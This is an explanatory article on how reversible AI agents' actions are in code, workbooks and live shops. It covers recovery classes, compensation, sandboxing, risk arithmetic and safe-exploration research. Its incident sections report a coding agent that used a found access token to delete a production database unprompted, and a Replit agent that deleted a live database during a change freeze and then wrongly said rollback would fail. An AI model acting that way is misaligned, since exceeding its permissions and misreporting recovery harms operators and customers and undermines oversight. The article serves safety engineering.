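# Reversibility and sandboxing for AI agents in code, spreadsheets and live commerce

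## What reversibility and sandboxing mean for an AI agent

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to do things such as edit files, send messages and place orders, often over many steps and without a person watching each one. Reversibility is the extent to which someone can undo the effects of these actions. Sandboxing restricts an agent to certain files, networks and accounts. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to "correct these product prices" and it makes a mistake. In a code repository, which stores program files and keeps every saved version, the result is a wrong line that a developer can revert before anyone releases it. In a workbook, the result is wrong cells, wrong totals in every formula that reads them, and perhaps an emailed copy that the undo command can't change. In a live shop, the result is orders from customers who have already paid the wrong price, and resetting the price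 doesn't change those orders.

### The basic terms

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, like running code or messaging other agents. A tool call is one such action together with its arguments, for example "set price" with a product number and a new amount. The environment is everything those calls can change. A coding agent's environment may be a single folder, while that of the agent in the live shop includes the customers, the payment company and the delivery firm, most of which the owner doesn't control.

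Exploration means trying actions without knowing their results in advance, to find one that works. Coding agents do this constantly. They change a line, run the tests, read the errors and change something else. An agent that explored the same way in a live shop would set a price to see whether the page updates, or place an order to see whether the checkout accepts the card.

There are two ways to recover from a bad action. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. Compensation is a later action, such as a refund, that makes up for the earlier one but leaves some loss or trace. An action is irreversible if neither is possible without unacceptable loss or effort.

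*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoration in this strict sense: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A log of every price change meets the first condition but may not meet the other two. A price change in the live shop fails the third as soon as a customer opens the page.

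Restoring the old state can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the whole saved copy. In all four test files, this brought back the original state but erased the second writer's work.

### Isolation and undo are separate protections

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, undo determines which of its changes someone can reverse afterwards, and an operator can easily have one without the other.

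The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, isolates commands but does not undo them. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a page of the product's manual, describes the limits that the operating system enforces on shell commands, the typed instructions an agent gives the computer. By default, these commands can write only inside the project folder, and they can contact only approved internet domains. In one of the sandbox's two modes, commands that stay within these limits run without an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse an action before it runs.

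Claude Code also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the code that the user can return to. But Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so rewinding does not reverse what a shell command did to a file. An agent could therefore delete a week of notes from the project folder with a shell command, and the user could recover them only from version control or a backup. The sandbox would not prevent this, because it protects the rest of the computer, not the project folder.

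In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The database was live, and customers depended on it. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, used an access token (a stored key) that it had found on the user's machine. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database; it did so as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also issues tokens limited to a single project. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent called had no such period.

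Railway recovered the data anyway, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The recovery depended on Railway's staff, and the founder of PocketOS had at first understood that they could not recover anything. Under Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, the deletion was not restorable from the customer's side. The recovery also did not reverse the disruption from the outage, which lasted 30 hours according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

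In a similar accident nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent then told the user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In *Artificial intelligence*, heise online explained that Replit was then using one database for preview, testing and production.

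Railway's main change after its accident was to make every deletion reversible for 48 hours, whichever route the request takes. Replit also worked on its rollback, but its most basic change was to isolate the agent from the live database. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, and the published app uses a separate one. Where isolation is available, it is the better protection, because it prevents the outage as well as the loss. But an agent that corrects prices in a live shop cannot work in a sandbox that excludes the shop, so its operator has to rely on restoration and compensation instead.

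Operators may struggle to find out how a given product lets them recover from an agent's wrong actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public research papers, manuals and governance documents about agents. They found a clear account of how the system controls access to tools in 40 of them, but a clear account of recovery after a wrong action in only 2. The sample is not representative because it favours technically detailed documents, and vendors may have recovery mechanisms they have not described publicly.

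### The principle, and what competes with it

The more easily and reliably someone can undo an agent's mistakes, the more freely the agent can explore, even if it makes more of them.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formalizes the idea that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The paper covers cases where a user changes the request while the agent is still working. It separates what the agent holds in its context, which the agent can always discard, from what the agent has already done to the world. Deleting a newly created file takes almost no effort. Cancelling a booked ticket incurs a fee, which no planning can avoid once the booking exists. If the agent has made a payment that has settled, and the new request rules that payment out, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request.

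The proof is short because each case follows directly from how Zhai and colleagues define their classes of action, and the result is arguably more a clarification than a discovery. One practical consequence is that, although a better model makes fewer mistakes, it cannot reduce the damage from one that has already happened. Only the tools and the way the work is arranged can do that, for example if a booking service adds a cancel function or the operator schedules payment last.

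Zhai and colleagues also tested a recovery rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. When the user changed the request, the agent went back only as far as its earliest action that conflicted with the new request and had no exact inverse. The results were about as good as starting over, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated. The study covers changed requests rather than errors, but the same reasoning applies because a mistaken action also conflicts with what the user wants.

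Three other considerations compete with reversibility, most obviously severity. A refund may compensate a customer for a wrong charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat their own scheme as a substitute for judging severity. Some irreversible actions also matter very little, such as sending a thank-you note to the wrong customer.

The likelihood of error also matters. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It lists reversibility as one of five factors that affect impact, along with others such as access to sensitive data. The agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task affect likelihood. The framework also notes that a change becomes hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract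 or a sale. This applies to a price in a live shop but not to one in a draft workbook.

Whether an action is authorised is a separate question from whether it can be undone. Cursor, describing an automatic reviewer it built for its coding agents, notes that a command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another, depending on what the user asked for and how serious an error would be. An agent does nothing wrong by permanently deleting a test database on request, but it oversteps if it changes a price the owner never mentioned, even if the owner can change it back within a minute.

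An operator can check much of an action's reversibility beforehand, which gives it one advantage over the likelihood of error as a basis for setting limits. The operator can look at the tools and contracts to find out whether a backup exists, who can restore it and how long a cancellation window lasts. But the operator can only forecast how often an agent will misread a request, and such forecasts tend to miss events like the PocketOS deletion.

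### What agents do at present

A February 2026 study by Anthropic offers some evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and had Claude label each call by field of work, risk, human involvement and other features. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while e-commerce, customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few percent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

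Research from outside the company is consistent with the first of these figures. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that 67% of them, and 90% of downloads, were for software development and related IT work. Tools that directly modify something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download counts do not show how often people ran the tools.

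Agents have therefore mostly been used in the field where actions are easiest to undo. That alone could explain much of the 0.8% figure, and it would be a mistake to apply that figure to shops.

The 73% is best read as an upper bound, because Claude did the labelling and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's staff found these errors by checking labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from inspecting the data behind the figure. Some of the actions may also not have been real, since Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample went through and suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

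Counting calls also gives extra weight to long coding sessions, in which an agent may edit files hundreds of times. If a customer-service agent looks up twenty records and then sends one email in each session, only about 5% of its calls are irreversible by Anthropic's standard, but every session ends with an irreversible act. The share of deployments that sometimes do something irreversible is therefore probably well above 0.8%.

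Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi would agree, since nobody can make the recipient forget it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Any percentage of irreversible actions therefore depends on which convention is used to count them.

The study also found that people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to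 supervise file edits, which the user can revert after interrupting, but interrupting after a payment or customer email has gone out is too late to prevent the harm.

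## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

An operator needs to know before an action runs whether anyone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme of November 2026 is an attempt to determine this for individual tool calls. It consists of a written specification, a program that assigns each call to a class, and a registry of real tools with a draft class for each.

### What exact restoration requires

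Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The record can be a version history or a copy made before the action.

Any of these conditions can fail on its own. One database tool in their tests overwrote a value and made the change permanent before the agent received a reply, so a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to reverse. The agent had the authority to write the old value back, but could do so only if someone had saved it first. The PocketOS deletion failed the authority condition.

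The condition about outsiders is the hardest to work around. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, a backup of the list can't undo the harm, because the company now has the information. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their top class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Their rules let an operator lower the class of some actions for a particular installation, but never the class of a disclosure.

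These conditions are stricter than the classical definition in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. Under that definition, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state, as Kang, Cho and colleagues note in *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system that scores tool calls by reversibility. The definition does not cover who may perform that sequence or who might see the result before it is undone.

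### Five classes, from R0 to R4

Each class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the scheme doesn't cover malfunctioning tools. A call with several effects gets the highest class among them.

- R0, no effect: the call changes nothing, as when an agent reads a file.
- R1, restorable: all three conditions hold. An agent edits a private file after saving a copy of it.
- R2, compensable: a known further action leads to a state that the actor accepts, at a limited cost that the actor can know beforehand. An agent books a room that the hotel will cancel for a fixed fee.
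- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of effort. The PocketOS deletion belongs here. So does any change to access rights, credentials, availability or physical things.
- R4, irreversible: the call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate. An agent publishes a confidential price list.

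A very small difference can separate R1 from R2. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted it, which normally returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses for the numbering. Hardly anyone would mind the leftover table, but Waghmare and Sufi class table creation as R2 because the restoration is not exact.

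An operator can sometimes lower an action's class by preparing for it. Overwriting database values is R4 in the registry, but it can become R1 if the operator's system first saves the old values and specifies how to restore them and how long to keep them. The system has to confirm the copy before the call runs, and if the copy fails, the original class applies. The classifier only checks for that confirmation. It does not make the backup, and it cannot detect whether the same call also triggered a payment elsewhere.

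### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. These roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4. Nothing corresponds to R3, because the classes depend on whether an inverse or compensating action exists, not on who would have to carry it out. By these definitions the PocketOS deletion might count as reversible, since Railway restored the data, even though the customer had no means of doing so.

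They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing in the world, such as reading a file. In ordinary computing usage, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that deletion meets this definition, so someone who took "idempotent" in a tool's documentation to mean "harmless" would allow deletions.

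From the classes, Zhai and colleagues derive a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (number of available tools)

If an agent has ten tools, of which one sends email, one takes payments, and the other eight only read or make reversible changes, its ratio (ρ) is 0.8. The operator can calculate this before the agent starts. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that the agent cannot undo without some loss. For this agent, that is at least four actions in a run of twenty steps.

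This last step does not follow from the definition, because the ratio counts tools and the conclusion is about how often the agent uses them. A shopping agent may read forty product pages for each payment, and a customer-service agent may send an email in every second step. The ratio also gives a tool that sends thank-you notes the same weight as one that wires money. It is still useful for comparing two configurations of the same agent, such as with and without the payment tool.

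### Where compensation comes from

Database researchers faced the same problem decades ago. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray of Tandem Computers sorted the actions within a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions are ordinary database changes, which the system can and must undo if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, cannot be undone.

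Gray also counted committing a transaction, which makes its changes permanent, as a real action. After that, only another transaction can alter the effects. If a company has underpaid someone, it runs another transaction to pay the difference, which Gray called a compensating transaction. Gray derived the transaction concept from contract law, where people also adjust a bad deal through further transactions, and noted that accountants correct the books by adding an entry, never by altering them. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave drilling a hole in metal as another real action and explained that one can only compensate for such actions. Gray's category is therefore wider than R4 and includes much of what Waghmare and Sufi would call compensable.

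Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, used compensation to organise long jobs. A long-running transaction holds on to parts of the database and delays everyone else. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, so that other work could run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. However, others can act on an intermediate result before a compensating transaction amends it.

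An agent that books travel or manages stock works much like a saga, but its tools belong to other companies. Trofimov and Novikov describe how compensation can go wrong in this setting. Suppose the agent submits a payment for an invoice and the connection drops before it gets a reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. Participants in a traditional database transaction have a procedure for resolving this uncertainty, but an outside tool usually has none unless its maker provides a way to look up what happened or makes it safe to repeat the request. An operator who counts refunds as compensation should check whether the tool offers either.

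Trofimov and Novikov's other case, which they call phantom compensation, has no technical fix. An agent sends an offer to a supplier, the supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but it doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. The only protection they see is to control whether and when outsiders can observe the action.

### Why a tool's name does not settle its class

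The arguments of a call can change its class. One of the file-editing tools in Waghmare and Sufi's tests has a preview option that shows the proposed edit without changing the file, so a call with that option is R0. Database queries are harder to classify, because a command that begins with SELECT usually only reads but can call a function that writes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore start from the class of the tool's broadest effect and go lower only when the arguments match a specific safe form. The absence of a word such as "delete" is not enough to lower the class, and a call that the program does not recognise gets R4.

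How an action is sorted also depends on its destination and on what the agent has done earlier. The same tool may send a message to the user's own notes or to a customer. In Waghmare and Sufi's program, once an agent has read data during a session, any later call that could carry data out counts as R4 unless the operator has approved every destination. This can include fetching a web page, since the requested address may contain data. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, likewise say that whether searching someone's email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has.

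An action can become harder to undo just because time passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sorts what agents do in finance into twelve classes, treats a trade as partially reversible within its cancel window and a released wire transfer as irreversible. An action's class is therefore valid only while the recovery window is open. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, which doesn't help a company that discovers the deletion on the third day.

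Whether an action can be undone can depend on software details that an operator would hardly think to ask about. Closing a browser tab, for example, doesn't belong to a single class. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to an unsaved draft when an agent closes a tab and the tab is reopened. Text typed into a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved every keystroke locally recovered the full draft in all three. The test used two short drafts, and the browsers differed in version and set-up, so the results can't be used to rank the browsers.

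Classifying each call separately also doesn't reliably show whether a series of calls can be undone. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously to save time. Both bookings succeed, putting the trip over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, and the customer is left with a non-refundable flight. If the agent had booked the hotel first and checked the total before booking the flight, it would have had only a cancellable booking to undo.

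### When restoring destroys later work

An otherwise safe undo can cause new damage if a colleague has edited the file since. The experiment in which restoring a saved file erased a second writer's paragraph was one of a set in which Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of recovering four test files. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and tried to remove only the agent's changes.

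All three methods worked when nobody else had edited the file. When a colleague had changed a separate paragraph, only the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, while the cautious method left the file alone. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, neither the merge nor the cautious method undid the edit, leaving the conflict for a person to resolve. Restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work every time.

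In the tests with Git, the version-control program that most developers use, the documented command for undoing an agent's commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. If the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files and the history but lost the markers that record that a merge is in progress. The result was worse when a contributor had added a commit on top of the agent's. Because the command steps back by one commit regardless of who made it, it removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk.

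The SQLite tests show that comparing a database with its starting state can hide lost data. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers then deleted the table to undo the agent's action. The database matched its original state, but the new row was gone. A more careful method worked for overwritten values. The researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. If someone had changed the same row since, the command left the newer value in place.

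These cases were staged, with two to four variants of each and edits made one after another. They don't show how often such accidents happen, and simultaneous edits could cause others. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an action is safe because an undo command exists. In effect, restoration has a fourth condition, that the undo must preserve later work. The other three can all hold while the undo destroys what a colleague has written, because colleagues are not outsiders.

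### How far the class depends on judgement

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. It places 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in R4. These classifications are draft judgements made with AI assistance, and the counts reflect which tools exist, not how often agents call them.

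Many MCP tools also carry safety labels written by their makers. The four labels cover whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches external parties. If a maker omits a label, the standard defaults to the worst case. None of the labels states whether the action can be undone. "Destructive" is the opposite of "additive", so the maker of an email tool can truthfully label it non-destructive, although nobody can unsend the email. Makers can also write false labels, and *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page for programmers by the protocol's developers, warns that software should never base decisions about tools on labels from an untrusted server.

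Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into classes to compare them with their registry. Read-only tools became R0, and tools that change things and reach external parties became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The resulting classes differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The labels gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. No combination of labels yields R2, so every compensable tool was a mismatch. If an operator required approval for tools classed R2 or higher, 20 tools would need it only under the registry and 41 only under the labels.

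The match rate is about three quarters, but 280 of the 363 matches are easy cases, tools that both methods put in R0. Among the 178 comparable tools that change something according to the registry, the two methods agree on only 83. The crude translation explains some of the disagreement, and neither method is known to be right. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed the labels on 98,291 tools and found that makers use them widely, but that the labels are too coarse to express what safe recovery would require, such as how to compensate for an action.

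The registry did not fare much better when one of its own authors checked it. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, and 75 ratings matched the registry. Of the rest, 67 were higher and only 6 lower. The agreement was concentrated at the two ends of the scale:

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
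| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and weighting the results by the registry's actual make-up raises the match rate from 51% to about 74%. But the review is weak evidence about which label is correct. For 139 of the tools, an AI system proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, and some proposals were wrong. One put a browser search tool in R0 because the AI system had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

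The review does show which assumptions people have to settle. Reviewers disagreed about whether an outsider might have seen the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. Suppose an agent edits a shared page and the software automatically notifies the page's followers. The specification doesn't count such incidental notices, so the edit is R1 if the old text is recoverable. A reviewer who thinks a notified follower has seen the change will rate it higher, and it is hard to call that rating wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's disagreement with Zhai and colleagues over sent emails depends on the same kind of choice.

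Once someone has made these choices, applying them is mechanical. Waghmare and Sufi's program returned the expected class in all 738 checks, but they derived the expected classes from the program's own rules, so the checks show that the program is consistent, not whether the classes are correct. An operator who adopts such a list should want to see the assumptions next to each class, especially for R1 to R3, where the review disagreed with the registry four times out of five and where the decision to let an agent act without asking mostly falls.

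### Serious harm from reversible actions

One objection to sorting actions this way is that irreversible actions can be trivial and reversible ones can do serious harm. A bank can unblock a card in seconds, but an agent that blocked it by mistake may already have left the cardholder stranded at a petrol station. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that reserves a meeting room in one branch of its work, sends invitations naming the room in another, and then cancels the reservation. The invitations do harm even if the agent can withdraw them.

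The objection is correct, and Waghmare and Sufi leave severity to a separate judgement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* instead combines severity and reversibility in a single scale of twelve classes, from reading data up to creating further agents. Filing a report with a regulator is near the top because it is irreversible and has legal effect, while creating further agents is at the top because it amplifies whatever they do. The order is a sensible guide to caution, but a reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether severity or irreversibility put an action there. R3 has a milder form of the same fault. It includes every change to access rights, although an administrator can often revoke a right with one click, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class mixes two ideas. It seems better to record the class and the worst plausible harm side by side.

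Reversibility still matters for serious harm, because it determines how much noticing a mistake helps. A wrong price may affect two orders if it is live for five minutes and hundreds if it is live over a weekend, so the damage depends on how quickly someone notices and resets the price. If a customer list leaks, noticing sooner may help the shop warn people, but it can't undo the leak.

### Eleven actions classified

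The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's criteria to actions from code, workbooks and shops. Someone else could reasonably place several of these actions one class higher or lower, so the last column gives the circumstances that would change the classification.

| Action | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | R0 | The agent passes the contents to an outside service (R4) |
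| Edit a private source file after saving a copy | R1 | A colleague has since changed the same lines (R3) |
| Commit changes to a local Git repository | R1 | A merge is in progress, or a colleague has committed on top (R3 unless someone has prepared for it) |
| Delete a live database that only the provider can recover | R3 | The provider has no backup either (R4) |
| Change a formula in a private workbook | R1 | No earlier version exists and nobody remembers the formula (R4) |
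| Overwrite a column in a workbook that colleagues are editing | R3 | A version history exists and nobody has touched the workbook since (R1) |
| Email a workbook to a client | R4 | The agent only saves the email as a draft (R1) |
| Save an unpublished product listing | R1 | The shop publishes it and customers see it (R2 or higher) |
| Change a price in a live shop | R2 | No customer has opened the page yet (R1) |
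| Order stock that the supplier will cancel for a fixed fee | R2 | The cancellation deadline has passed (R3 or R4) |
| Give a contractor administrator rights to the shop | R3 | The contractor has already downloaded customer records (R4) |

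## Working out how much trial and error is safe

A class such as R1 or R3 describes how someone could recover from one action. An operator also has to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes, how many of them people will notice in time, and how much damage the rest will do. The formula below is illustrative, not an established standard, but it shows which of these numbers matters most.

### The average cost of a try

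Let p be the chance that a try is a mistake. Let d be the chance that a person or an automatic check notices the mistake within the recovery window, the time during which someone can still restore or compensate the action. Undoing a mistake costs c, and a mistake that nobody undoes causes a lasting loss L. The average cost of one try is then:

- with undo: p × [d × c + (1 − d) × L]
- without undo: p × L

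Suppose one try in ten is a mistake (p = 0.1), someone notices 95% of mistakes in time to undo them (d = 0.95), undoing one costs €1, and a lasting mistake costs €500. With undo, a try costs on average 0.1 × (0.95 × €1 + 0.05 × €500), or about €2.60. Without undo, the average is €50.

Mistakes that nobody notices account for €2.50 of the €2.60, although they are only one mistake in twenty. Undoing mistakes accounts for about 10 cents, so a cheaper undo would save very little, while better checking would save a lot. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time, with results rounded to ten cents.

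| What changes | Average cost of a try |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €2.60 |
| Undoing is free | €2.50 |
| Undoing costs €20, for example because of a cancellation fee | €4.40 |
| The agent makes half as many mistakes | €1.30 |
| Someone notices 99% of mistakes in time | €0.60 |
| The undo fails one time in ten | €7.30 |
| Nobody checks | €50.00 |

An agent that explores usually needs several tries. If one try in five finds a solution, the agent needs five tries on average, which cost about €13 with undo and €250 without. If the solution is worth €100, the owner should let the agent explore only if undo is available.

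Operators rarely know these numbers well. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent with a 3% error rate still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 actions without a mistake. Estimating d is even harder because unnoticed mistakes aren't recorded. Operators can measure it by planting known errors in a test copy and counting how many the checks catch.

The average loss can also be small even when the worst loss would bankrupt the operator. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €5 million costs €500 on average, but a small shop can't treat it like a €500 expense. For losses of that size, the operator should limit the worst case rather than rely on the average.

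### How small risks add up

If each irreversible action has the same chance p of being a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one lasting mistake in n actions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% error rate, an agent has about a 15% chance of making at least one lasting mistake in 8 irreversible actions, and about an 87% chance in 100. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, and at that rate an agent would take 8 irreversible actions in 1,000 calls. The chance of a lasting mistake passes 50% at the 35th irreversible action. To keep it below 5% over 100 such actions, the agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000, an error rate about forty times lower.

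Undoing mistakes reduces the risk of lasting damage, just as using an agent that makes far fewer mistakes would. If 2% of an agent's actions would cause lasting damage, and someone notices and reverses 95% of those mistakes, the chance of lasting damage falls to 0.1% per action. Over 100 actions, the chance of any lasting damage is then about 10%, compared with 87% without undo.

An agent's mistakes are often not independent. If it wrongly assumes that a supplier's prices include tax, it will get every price on the list wrong. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 100 actions are wrong and a 98% chance that none are. The average is still two mistakes, and the chance of having any is only 2%. But the chance of ten or more is 1 in 50, compared with less than 1 in 10,000 when mistakes are independent. At €500 per mistake, getting all 100 actions wrong would lose €50,000.

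Correlation affects the checks too. A hundred wrong prices are easier to spot than one, which raises d. But if a second AI system reviews the changes and makes the same assumption about tax, it will approve them all.

A faster agent can do more damage by repeating a mistake before anyone checks. If it changes one price per second and the owner checks every ten minutes, a single wrong assumption can affect 600 products. Requiring a check after every 20 changes would limit that to 20 products. The number of actions between checks is therefore a better measure of exposure than the time between them.

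### Staying where return is possible

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers in this field worked on safe trial and error long before language-model agents existed. Most of their exploration methods assumed that the environment was ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

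"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" defines safety as the ability to return to the starting point. An agent's plan is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, it can get back to where it started with a probability of at least δ. With δ = 0.98, the agent may take up to a 2% risk of being unable to return.

Moldovan and Abbeel also showed why some simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe actions is not enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe plan and an unsafe one. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough either. In one of their examples, the agent is certain that one of two routes leads back but doesn't know which. An operator who knows that one of two backups is intact, but not which, is in a similar position.

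Deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Any plan that meets it is safe, but the method also rejects some safe plans.

The test used a simulated Mars rover and real height data for an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and the score was the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain.

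| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. This suggests that safety limits don't always slow exploration. Too much caution also reduced learning, since the rover learned most when it accepted up to a 30% risk of being unable to return. These results come from one simulated area, and the best risk limit would depend on the terrain and the value of the rover.

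The rover is also an early example of an agent that acts faster than people can supervise it. Signals from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, during which the rover could travel about 20 metres. An agent that makes one tool call per second would make about 1,000 in that time.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* required a model of how the environment might behave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) described a later method that gave similar guarantees with less computation. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues dropped the model, which meant losing the guarantee. Their agent instead learned two policies (rules for choosing actions) side by side. The forward policy attempted the task, and the reset policy tried to restore the starting state.

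The reset policy could also block an action if it estimated that it couldn't recover well enough afterwards. In the simplest setting, the estimate is the probability that a reset will succeed. If it was below a threshold, the action didn't run and the reset policy took over. If resets kept failing, the agent asked for a hard reset, in which a person would have to put everything back.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation of a robot arm pushing a puck, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than with the standard method but eventually did as well, with half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with the standard method and reached a better final score.

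Too much caution could stop the agent from learning. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimators and compared ways of combining them. In the world of squares, the agent explored efficiently only when every estimate had to fall below the threshold before an action was blocked. When one low estimate was enough, a high threshold kept the agent from solving the task.

The method has two limits that matter for agents in live systems. The agent can't learn to avoid a danger until it has met that danger or a similar one, so an agent learning this way in a shop would have to make some irreversible mistakes first. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or just pushed a block out of reach.

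### Penalising the loss of options

An agent that may never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this example to argue for a penalty in place of a ban. At each step, the agent receives:

task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline state)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent walks around a vase in its path, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

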